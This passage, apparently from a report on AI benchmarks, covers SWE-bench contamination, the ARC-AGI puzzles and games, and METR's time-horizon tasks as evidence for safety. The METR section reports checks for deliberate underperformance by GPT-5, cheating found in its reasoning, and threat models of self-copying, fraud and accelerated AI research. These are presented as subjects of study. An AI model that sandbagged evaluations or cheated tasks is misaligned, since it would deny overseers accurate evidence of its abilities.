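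Buyers rarely see such comparisons. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with the results of an audit, a list of requirements that the tests depend on but the task doesn't state, checks for leaks, and a second score on the cleanest tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have mentioned signs of memorisation in footnotes to their SWE-bench scores, but have kept reporting them. OpenAI also reports results on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE, which other developers can't train on and outsiders can't check.

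## The ARC-AGI puzzles and games

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later renamed ARC-AGI. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, by which Chollet means a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. He published some puzzles for practice and kept others in a private set for scoring, whereas SWE-bench's tasks were all made public. He wanted puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, an aim that three versions have now tested over seven years.

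### One puzzle

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and there are ten colours. Language models usually receive each colour as a digit. Here is one pair from an invented puzzle, in which 0 is black, 3 is green and 6 is magenta:

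```
First grid       Second grid
0 0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0 3      0 3 3 3 0 3
0 3 0 3 0 3      0 3 6 3 0 3
0 3 3 3 0 0      0 3 3 3 0 0
```

The cell inside the green loop has turned magenta, and the line on the right has had no effect. Another pair might include a loop with a gap, which stays black inside. The new grid could then hold several loops of different shapes, and the solver would have to fill only the closed ones.

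The ARC-AGI puzzles require no language or schooling. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that they assume only ideas that children usually have before the age of four, such as objects, inside and outside, and small numbers. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering earlier puzzles should not help. Two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version scored 97 and 98 percent, and together they solved all of them.

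### From 0 percent to 87.5

Language models made almost no progress on the puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) quoted.

Programs built for the puzzles did better. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run competitions, gives the history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In 2020 the winning program in the first ARC contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, scored about 20 percent on the private set. It searched a library of hand-written grid operations for a combination that fitted the examples. The best program in 2024 scored 53.5 percent using *test-time training*, which meant training its model a little more on each puzzle's own examples before answering it.

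In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on 100 *semi-private* puzzles within the foundation's $10,000 limit on computing, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The foundation doesn't publish the semi-private puzzles, but it sends them over the internet to companies' models, so a company could in principle record them. The fully private puzzles stay inside the Kaggle competition, where programs run without an internet connection.

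OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles. The foundation had not tested a version without that training when it announced the result, so it could not say how much the training had helped.

### The claim to have spotted reasoning models

The foundation takes credit for recognising the significance of o3. ARC Prize (2025) wrote that its benchmark "pinpointed the arrival" of reasoning systems, and *ARC-AGI-3* says it was the only benchmark at the time to identify that change precisely.

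Between 2020 and 2024, developers made language models much larger, and scores on most tests rose as a result, but scores on ARC hardly moved. o3's jump on ARC was therefore good evidence that it differed from earlier models in more than size. Chollet drew that conclusion at once, writing that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3".

But the score rose only after the new kind of model had arrived. OpenAI had released a first version of o1 in September 2024 and reported large gains in competition mathematics, so ARC was not the only sign. GPT-4o's score of 5 percent did not indicate that another model would reach 75 percent within the year. The 75 percent score was more useful as an early sign of what came next. Coding agents built on reasoning models became widely used during 2025, and anyone who took Chollet's advice had several months to prepare for them.

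o3's score alone would also have been a poor signal, because very limited programs can do quite well on the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters that starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solves 20 percent of the first version's evaluation puzzles. Another network, with 7 million parameters, solves 45 percent. Neither can hold a conversation or write a program. o3's score was informative because a general-purpose model had achieved it.

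### ARC-AGI-2

The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with about 30 for the first version. Between two and ten people tried each new puzzle, and the foundation kept it only if at least two solved it. This ensures that some people can solve each puzzle, but not that a typical person can solve most of them.

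Early results were low and sometimes hard to interpret. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that o4-mini at high effort answered only 11 of 120 puzzles and got about two right. On the first version of the benchmark, it answered 29 of 100 and got 89 percent of those right. ARC Prize asked readers not to quote such figures because it expected the unanswered puzzles to be harder.

By the end of 2025 there were two sets of scores, one from a Kaggle competition that limited cost and one from commercial models without such limits. A team from Nvidia called NVARC came first of 1,455 in the competition, scoring 24.03 percent on the private set at 20 cents per puzzle. It used a small model, many computer-generated practice puzzles and test-time training. Among the commercial models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 percent at 81 cents per puzzle, and TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence*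 (2025) gives 45 percent for Gemini 3 Deep Think at $77 per puzzle.

The company Poetiq then raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 percent to 54 percent by changing only the harness, so the earlier score was clearly not an upper bound on what the model could do. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Poetiq's software has the model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, has the model fix any errors and combines several independent attempts. This raised the cost to about $31 per puzzle.

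The foundation announced its 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent on the private set, and that four teams passed the 85 percent target that nobody had reached in the previous two years. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score. All the winning programs are open source and work offline.

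*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems. It is based on an open model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder compressed to fit on four graphics processors. Several copies of the model work separately on a puzzle, each writing and testing programs that might reproduce the examples. Another copy then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22 percent on the semi-private puzzles, which Kaggle uses for the leaderboard it shows during the contest. Frieder attributes the score to many choices about design and training rather than to a single trick.

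The second version stayed difficult for AI systems for much less time than the first. Less than two years after its release, programs that anyone can download solve about nine in ten of its hidden puzzles.

### How generated puzzles defeat a private set

The foundation believes that developers had fitted their models to the first two versions, deliberately or not. Its evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)". Green and magenta are the colours that ARC puzzles use for 3 and 6.

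Gemini's training data must therefore have included ARC material. The model could have learned the colour code from ordinary web pages, because ARC's public puzzles and the software for displaying them have been online since 2019. Like reciting the BIG-bench canary string, reproducing the code shows exposure to the test, but it doesn't establish that Google trained Gemini on large numbers of ARC puzzles or how much any such training raised its score.

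A developer who wanted to train for the test would not need the hidden puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple method in which a model invents new puzzles in the same style and tries to solve them. Software can easily check each solution by testing whether the proposed rule reproduces the example grids. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and repeats the process with the improved model. This can produce millions of puzzles.

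Some invented numbers show why secrecy is no defence. Suppose that every rule consists of three operations in a row, such as mirroring, recolouring and filling, chosen from a stock of 100. There are then 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 possible rules. If the developer generates ten million puzzles at random, the chance that a particular rule never comes up is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.00005

A private set of 120 puzzles would then have only about a 0.5 percent chance of containing any rule that the model had not practised. Without any puzzle having leaked, the model would only have to recognise which familiar rule applies instead of working out anything new.

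A new test of the same kind, as GSM1k was, would not detect this, because the practice would help equally on both sets. The test-maker has to change the kind of problem. If the rules in this example had four operations instead of three, there would be 100 million possible rules, and ten million puzzles would cover only about 10 percent of them. Operations from outside the stock of 100 would be new to the model however much it had practised. The foundation therefore says that private sets should now differ in kind from any published examples.

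Real puzzles are less regular than this, and practice on generated puzzles does not guarantee a high score. NVARC relied heavily on such practice in 2025 and still failed three quarters of the private set. As with training on SVG drawing, whether this practice counts as fitting depends on what the test is for. The puzzles were meant to measure how well a system handles tasks it has not prepared for, and a model with that much practice can pass without showing this ability.

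### Games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation replaced puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares one game to a maze with guards and moving patrols, all of which the player has to discover by experimenting.

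Nothing happens until the player makes a move, so quick reactions don't matter. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable objects such as keys or flowers, so that knowledge of other games wouldn't help.

The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. Of the games that passed, the foundation published 25 and kept 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and rely on different ideas, so practising on imitations of the public games should help less than it did with the puzzles.

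A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

The human number of actions is the median among testers who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions gets a quarter of the marks. One that takes ten times as many would get 1 percent, but the foundation stops a model after five times the human number to save money. Only actions in the game count, so the time a model spends thinking between moves doesn't affect its score.

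Later levels also count for more. In a six-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 6, for a total of 21. Suppose that people need ten actions for each of the first three levels, and a model needs 10, 20 and 20 and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 21 ≈ 11%

although it has completed half of the levels.

People do not score 100 percent on this scale either. The foundation says that humans can solve all of the games, but this means only that at least two people solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public records that the average tester scored 48 percent. To score 100 percent, a player would have to finish every level as fast as the median successful tester. That is a sensible target for an AI system, but comparing a model's score with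 it makes ordinary people look better at the games than they are.

### From below 1 percent to 99.9

The leading models failed almost completely at first. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.5 percent, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 percent and Grok-4.20 scored 0.1 percent. A model could score 0.5 percent by finishing only the first level of one game in ten, at human speed.

The games were already easier for AI in general than these figures suggest. In a trial competition in summer 2025, a small neural network scored 12.58 percent on three hidden games by learning which actions changed the picture and trying those more often. The trial used different games, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a more or less blind search had made some progress, while most language models made almost none.

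The table gives official scores from 2026. The foundation's standard harness is the same for every model, while a provider adapter uses the developer's own system for managing the model's memory.

| Model | Month reported | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
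| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96 percent of levels. The foundation had expected models to keep needing much more exploration than people to solve the games, and it acknowledged in September that this had been wrong. In April it had written that machines capable of "highly efficient adaptation" to produce major innovations were still well out of reach. Less than six months later, a model was adapting efficiently to small games, although learning a small game is still far from producing a major innovation.

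Astra's 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried.

Open models have caught up quickly too. Tufa Labs won the Kaggle competition in December with 72.56 percent, using a program that had to work offline. Frieder's system scored 75.56 percent on the contest leaderboard with one graphics processor and nine hours of running time. It played in short bursts and kept files listing the rules it had confirmed and those it had ruled out. Its model had not been trained on the test games.

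### The dispute over the harness

In March, the foundation tested models with no tools and a short instruction to win the game. It wanted to know how a general model handles something new, and it argued that future AGI systems would not need "task-specific external handholding". It had also seen a harness built at Duke University raise Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but leave it at 0 on another. The foundation concluded that such software works only on games like those its designers have seen.

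The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation also examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and traced their scores of under 1 percent to three recurring reasoning errors.

OpenAI read similar records in July and found another cause. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its past actions and brief notes, but not the plans or conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold no more than 42 grids. In a long game, the model therefore lost the record of its early experiments.

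OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and instead of deleting old messages, it used *compaction*, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

OpenAI's argument is sound, even though the company benefits from higher scores. Both settings are standard in its own products and aren't specific to games, so they don't break the foundation's rule against special preparation. They also make the comparison with people fairer, because human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment before, while models in the standard harness could not.

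The Duke harness also restored the model's memory, by letting it search its complete history of moves with short programs. The foundation had attributed the jump to 97.1 percent to a handcrafted strategy, but at least part of it may have come from this access to past moves. Faisal reports that in December the foundation gave first prize in its paper competition to Alexis Fox and co-authors for a method of this kind. Fox had also worked on the Duke harness.

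### Outside harnesses

Other groups soon reported nearly perfect scores. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness that has a model write the rules of each game as a program. The model checks the program against everything that has happened so far, corrects it when a prediction fails, and uses it to plan moves. Schema got about 99 percent with two Claude models and 95.35 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar result, and Four Signals' *Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Opus 5 reached 100 percent inside an Nvidia harness called AVO.

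These scores are much weaker evidence than the official ones. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) distinguishes Kaggle entries, which play hidden games offline within nine hours, from systems such as AVO, which play the public games with no time limit and whose makers report the scores themselves. The public games are easier, and harness designers can study them first. To illustrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

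Reruns also raised Schema's scores. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with another model or a higher effort setting and kept the better result. They disclose this, and the reruns cannot explain most of the rise from single digits to 99 percent. Their results show that models with very low official scores could work out the rules of unfamiliar games when they had a good way to record and test their ideas.

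### The foundation's reply

In September the foundation agreed to publish both kinds of score because they measure different things. The standard harness compares all models under identical conditions, and each model has to decide what to write down for later. The provider adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

Both have drawbacks. The adapters differ from company to company, and OpenAI does not show outsiders the reasoning that its adapter preserves. The standard harness partly measures how well a model takes notes. Astra was very good at this and invented a compact code for the positions and lengths of objects. Its note-taking may explain some of its lead over Sol.

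An unexpected September result supports this reading. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5 percent at its low reasoning setting but 35.2 percent with reasoning switched off, probably because a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. With the provider adapter, Astra scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every reasoning setting.

The choice of harness can also change the ranking. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points under standard conditions, but GPT-6.2 Astra gets a perfect score with its adapter. The adapter score is the better guide to what a model can do in use, because people normally use models with their memory intact.

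### What the March failures meant

The March 2026 scores were accurate for models that do not retain their reasoning between moves. Anyone who treated them as upper bounds when making a safety decision would have underestimated the models' ability.

The harness explains only part of the low scores. Even with both of OpenAI's settings, Sol scored 38.3 percent on the easier public games, below OpenAI's estimate for the average person. Between July and September, the best official score under standard conditions rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which suggests a large improvement in the models themselves. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* had raised the possibility that the low scores were an artefact that would disappear once models had better memories or understood unfamiliar games better. Both improvements seem to have contributed to the higher scores.

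The games gave very little early warning. Only weeks after a score of 7.8 percent in July, a model scored 99.9 percent. A version of the test that let models retain their reasoning would probably have shown progress sooner, since Sol could already score 38.3 percent in July with that setting.

It is harder to say whether the later passes involve fitting. The foundation warns that developers could train models on large numbers of generated games, just as they could with puzzles, and no outsider can check whether OpenAI did. Such training is less likely to explain a nearly perfect score on the games, because the hidden games differ more from the published ones than the hidden puzzles did from theirs. The foundation called Astra's result meaningful progress but not AGI, pointing out that the games are small and predictable and always have a definite goal.

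### ARC-AGI-4 and ActiveVision

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. That may mean giving up the series' original rule that tasks should be easy for people, since most people find inventing new ideas hard too.

Some tasks are still easy for people and hard for models. On ActiveVision, a vision test from July 2026, people scored 96.1 percent and the best model tested scored 10.6 percent. That model is older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the gap may already have narrowed. It would be worth rerunning the test with the newest models, letting them keep their reasoning and use tools to enlarge parts of an image, before treating 10.6 percent as a limit on what AI can see.

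## METR's long tasks and the search for an upper bound

The non-profit organisation METR gives AI models long programming and research tasks. The results matter more than low scores on the ARC games, which misled people about what models could do but had few consequences. As long as a model fails METR's tasks, its developer can argue that it can't yet work alone well enough to be dangerous. By early 2026 the best models were failing so few of these tasks that developers could barely make that argument.

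### Arguing from failure

An AI system that could work for weeks without supervision might copy itself onto computers its developer doesn't control, commit fraud, or speed up AI research so much that nobody could test new models in time. Trying these things out would be risky, so testers use ordinary jobs that need the same skills, such as setting up a server or finding a bug in an unfamiliar program. If a model fails these even after testers have tried carefully to get its best performance, it very probably can't do the dangerous things, which are harder.

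That conclusion holds only for the model on the day of the test. Users find better ways to use a model after its release, and the developer may keep training it. AI companies therefore set a warning level some way below the danger level in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for handling dangerous abilities. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, called for new tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold. Anthropic aimed to set the warning level low enough that a model reaching it would still need about six times more computing power to become dangerous. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework also relies on "early warning" tests.

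A model that crosses a warning level may still be safe, but its developer can no longer cite the failed tasks as evidence of that, and has to add safeguards or find another argument for the model's safety.

Failures are also not reassuring if the model failed on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked for this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. Another AI read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming deliberately. This also exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether anything could make the results misleading. The checklist is useful, but it depends on OpenAI answering honestly about its own model.

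### Paying for hard tasks

By early 2024 METR was offering to pay members of the public for tasks. A good idea earned a one in ten chance of $200, and a full specification earned $200. For a working task, METR paid three times what it would cost to hire a person to do it, plus a bonus if the task had qualities METR needed more of. A task that took an engineer ten hours at $100 an hour would earn $3,000, or $4,500 with a 50 percent bonus.

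METR wanted tasks that would take a professional more than two hours, including some that would take more than 20. The full set had to let METR conclude that an agent was quite likely to pose a catastrophic risk if it passed most of the tasks, and very unlikely to if it made very little progress on any of them.

The tasks also had to be hard for different reasons. If every task required logging in to websites, and models were bad at that, one small improvement could turn many failures into passes at once. If the obstacles vary and the difficulty is spread evenly, scores should rise gradually, which gives better warning. METR preferred the difficulty to come from ordinary nuisances, such as software that won't install or data that needs cleaning, rather than from a single clever puzzle.

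Contributors had to keep tasks and solutions off the public Web and turn off their ChatGPT history while they worked, so that the material wouldn't end up in AI developers' training data. METR still takes precautions when it runs the private tasks. For open models, for example, it looks for a hosting company that won't keep a record of the tasks.

Keeping the tasks secret matters more here than in most tests. A model that has memorised the answers will seem more capable than it is. For a safety test, that error is on the cautious side, but it hides a failure that would have been informative, and hard tasks are expensive to replace. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from inspecting the tasks for faults, though METR publishes its results and analysis code, which others have reanalysed.

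### From human hours to a time horizon

The percentage of tasks a model passes is hard to relate to danger. In 2025 METR introduced the *time horizon*, which measures a model by how long the tasks it can do would take a skilled person. The model itself usually takes much less time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases the length of a task on how long it takes human professionals. METR hires people in software, machine learning or computer security, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, with the same instructions as the models. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary mean.

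METR then chooses a harness for the model on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got the score without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the h and k that make the actual results most likely. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

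Suppose that a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths:

| Time a skilled person needs | Successes out of 20 | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 18 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 13 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 33% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 11% |

The best fit has h at 2 hours and k very close to 1. For a one-hour task, the formula gives a success rate of 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 67 percent. The model's horizon is two hours, although none of the tasks was that long. The same curve reaches 80 percent at about 30 minutes, so the horizon is much shorter for an employer who needs reliable work.

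A model that succeeds half the time overall can still succeed or fail consistently on many individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How firm the numbers are

The human times are the weakest part of the method. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, people in the original study failed a task if they gave up, answered wrongly or ran past eight hours, and METR used only the times of those who succeeded. If mostly the fast workers finish a hard task, the task will look shorter than it is. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler estimates that counting the failed attempts would raise models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR expects an error in the other direction,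 because its contractors start each task without knowing the project and take longer than someone who already knows it.

These errors affect the trend less. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor. The doubling time would change if METR had tended to hire more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether it had.

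However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length beyond that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress on METR's chart was nevertheless faster after the easier stretch, which makes it more impressive, since extending the line from that stretch could have led someone to expect too much of the next one.

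### Running out of failures

In January 2026 METR enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The longer tasks brought the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 down from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

The improvement lasted about three weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 passed more than 80 percent of the tasks and could not reliably do only about a dozen. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gives the model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Another METR researcher put the upper limit at 60 hours.

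| Model | Estimated horizon | Confidence interval | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 | 5.5 |

The figures in every row but the last come from January and are probably a little high. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting mistake. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and older models' by less. As the test saturates, the results depend more on modelling choices such as how the curve is fitted.

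A simplified case shows why the upper limit runs away. Take ten tasks, each 16 hours long, and the curve from the earlier example, with k equal to 1. The number of passes then fixes the horizon:

| Passes out of 10 | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16 hours |
| 6 | 24 hours |
| 7 | 37 hours |
| 8 | 64 hours |
| 9 | 144 hours |
| 10 | no upper limit |

Going from five passes to six adds 8 hours to a model's estimated horizon, while going from eight to nine adds 80. A model that fails one or two tasks might easily have failed one more or one fewer by luck, so its horizon could be almost anywhere above a day. Only tasks that the model fails can keep the curve low at long task lengths.

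The upper limit is what matters for a safety argument. Suppose that a company considers a horizon of 160 hours dangerous, which is about a month of work. It tests every six months, and horizons double every four months, so a model's successor could be 2.8 times better by the next test. The company allows another factor of 2 for better elicitation. Its warning level is then

160 / (2.8 × 2) ≈ 29 hours

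Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours is well below the warning level, but the upper limit of the estimate is more than twice that level. The tests therefore can't show that the model is below the warning level, though it probably is. METR had a milder version of this problem with Opus 4.5, when it said it would be surprised by a horizon above 20 hours. That judgement was sensible, but it was based partly on its staff's experience with the model and not only on the tasks the model failed.

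METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the enlarged test "nearly saturated". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Other tests based on how long tasks take humans have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's horizon on tasks it must answer without writing out its reasoning is between 8 minutes and an hour. The range is wide because Astra passes nearly every task. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected such horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028.

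### The price of longer tasks

The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but the human baseline makes that expensive. Suppose METR wants 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, and two people to complete every one:

50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours

That is 80 working weeks for one specialist. The METR researcher who made this calculation thought it could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks. Some people will also fail, and METR needs successful attempts to measure how long a task takes.

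The cost rises as the models improve. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, and next year's equivalent would be 50 tasks of 320 hours and 32,000 hours of work. More money can't remove the delay, because a 320-hour task takes one person eight working weeks, during which the models' horizon would grow by about 40 percent.

METR has mostly avoided this cost by estimating how long tasks take people. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set, and used experts' guesses or times from quality checks for the others. This lets METR keep using the test, but the lengths are least reliable for the longest tasks, which determine the upper limit.

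Long tasks are cheaper to create when their results are easy to check. In April 2026 METR published early results from MirrorCode, in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program. Agents could already complete some tasks that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a program with 16,000 lines of code, so agents may not keep failing these tasks for long either.

### The November suite

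METR released the next version of its task suite on 20 November 2026, with tasks far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities needed for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are again estimates. In January, Cotra expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would pass 40. A working week is about 40 hours, so AI had roughly reached that higher figure a month before the end of the year, although on a different set of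 tasks.

Models still fail when success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures are valuable because a system that can't choose worthwhile research is unlikely to take over a research programme. But there are few such tasks, people have to mark them, and models are getting better at them. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's designs "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

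Models do worse on real workplace tasks than the time horizons suggest. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to calculate the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave lengths 33 times greater than those from OpenAI's data and 41 times greater than those from Google's. Some of the difference may be because employees hand over harder work as models improve, but METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

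Naam's point is a good objection to forecasts that treat the horizon as a measure of useful work, but it is less of a problem for the safety argument. A model that fails tidy tasks with clear instructions will almost certainly fail messy ones, so tidy tasks are a cautious choice for setting an upper bound. Once the model passes them, the company loses its evidence of safety. The pass isn't evidence of danger either, because it doesn't show how the model would do in a messier setting.

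In early 2026 a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, thought it likely that by mid-2027 no benchmark made in or before 2026 would be able to rule out dangerous abilities in the best models. The researcher assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. The forecast already looks about right for software tasks, but it could turn out wrong if models improve at the judgement tasks more slowly than they have so far.

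### What developers use instead

The same researcher discussed several substitutes, including staff surveys, studies of how much AI helps people, and risk assessments by outsiders. Another suggestion was to use unsolved problems, since they need no human baseline.

Anthropic was already relying on a survey in February 2026. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the tests that had ruled out a higher danger level for earlier models, so the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. They said no. Their answer is some evidence, because people who use a model every day notice weaknesses that no test covers. Still, outsiders have little reason to trust a poll of 16 employees whose employer wants to release the model.

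Experts can also be wrong without any conflict of interest. Within two months, Cotra thought her January forecast for software was much too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team hadn't expected AI to be speeding up research substantially until they looked inside Anthropic that autumn.

Later in the year, developers gave estimates of that speed-up in *system cards*, the reports on testing and risk that they publish with their models. The September card for Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 times or more, according to Mowshowitz, and one for a Claude Haiku model gave about 1.7. Google's card for Gemini 4 Argon supplied some of the workplace data that Naam used. These figures measure the danger more directly than any programming task does, since accelerating AI research is one of the risks the frameworks are meant to detect. But they come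 from internal records that only the developer can see. They are also estimates that depend on how the company calculates them, rather than tasks that a model visibly fails.

Studies of how much AI helps people, known as *uplift studies*, can be more objective. METR's first, in 2025, found no significant gain in programmers' productivity. As more people adopted AI, the participants and tasks in the follow-up stopped being a fair sample, so METR redesigned it. For instance, programmers who benefit most from AI may refuse to take part if they might have to work without it.

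METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this by giving everyone an AI model. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The design is good, but this was a pilot with only one task, whose result was easy to measure. It also doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

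The main objection to uplift studies is that they are slow. A study of whether AI helps people develop biological weapons took months, and the developer may release a stronger model before such a study is finished. The measured uplift can also depend on which tasks people choose. Someone with a good AI model may take on more of the work it does well, and METR has shown that the gain on their old tasks can then differ greatly from the gain on their new tasks, or from the gain in the value of their work.

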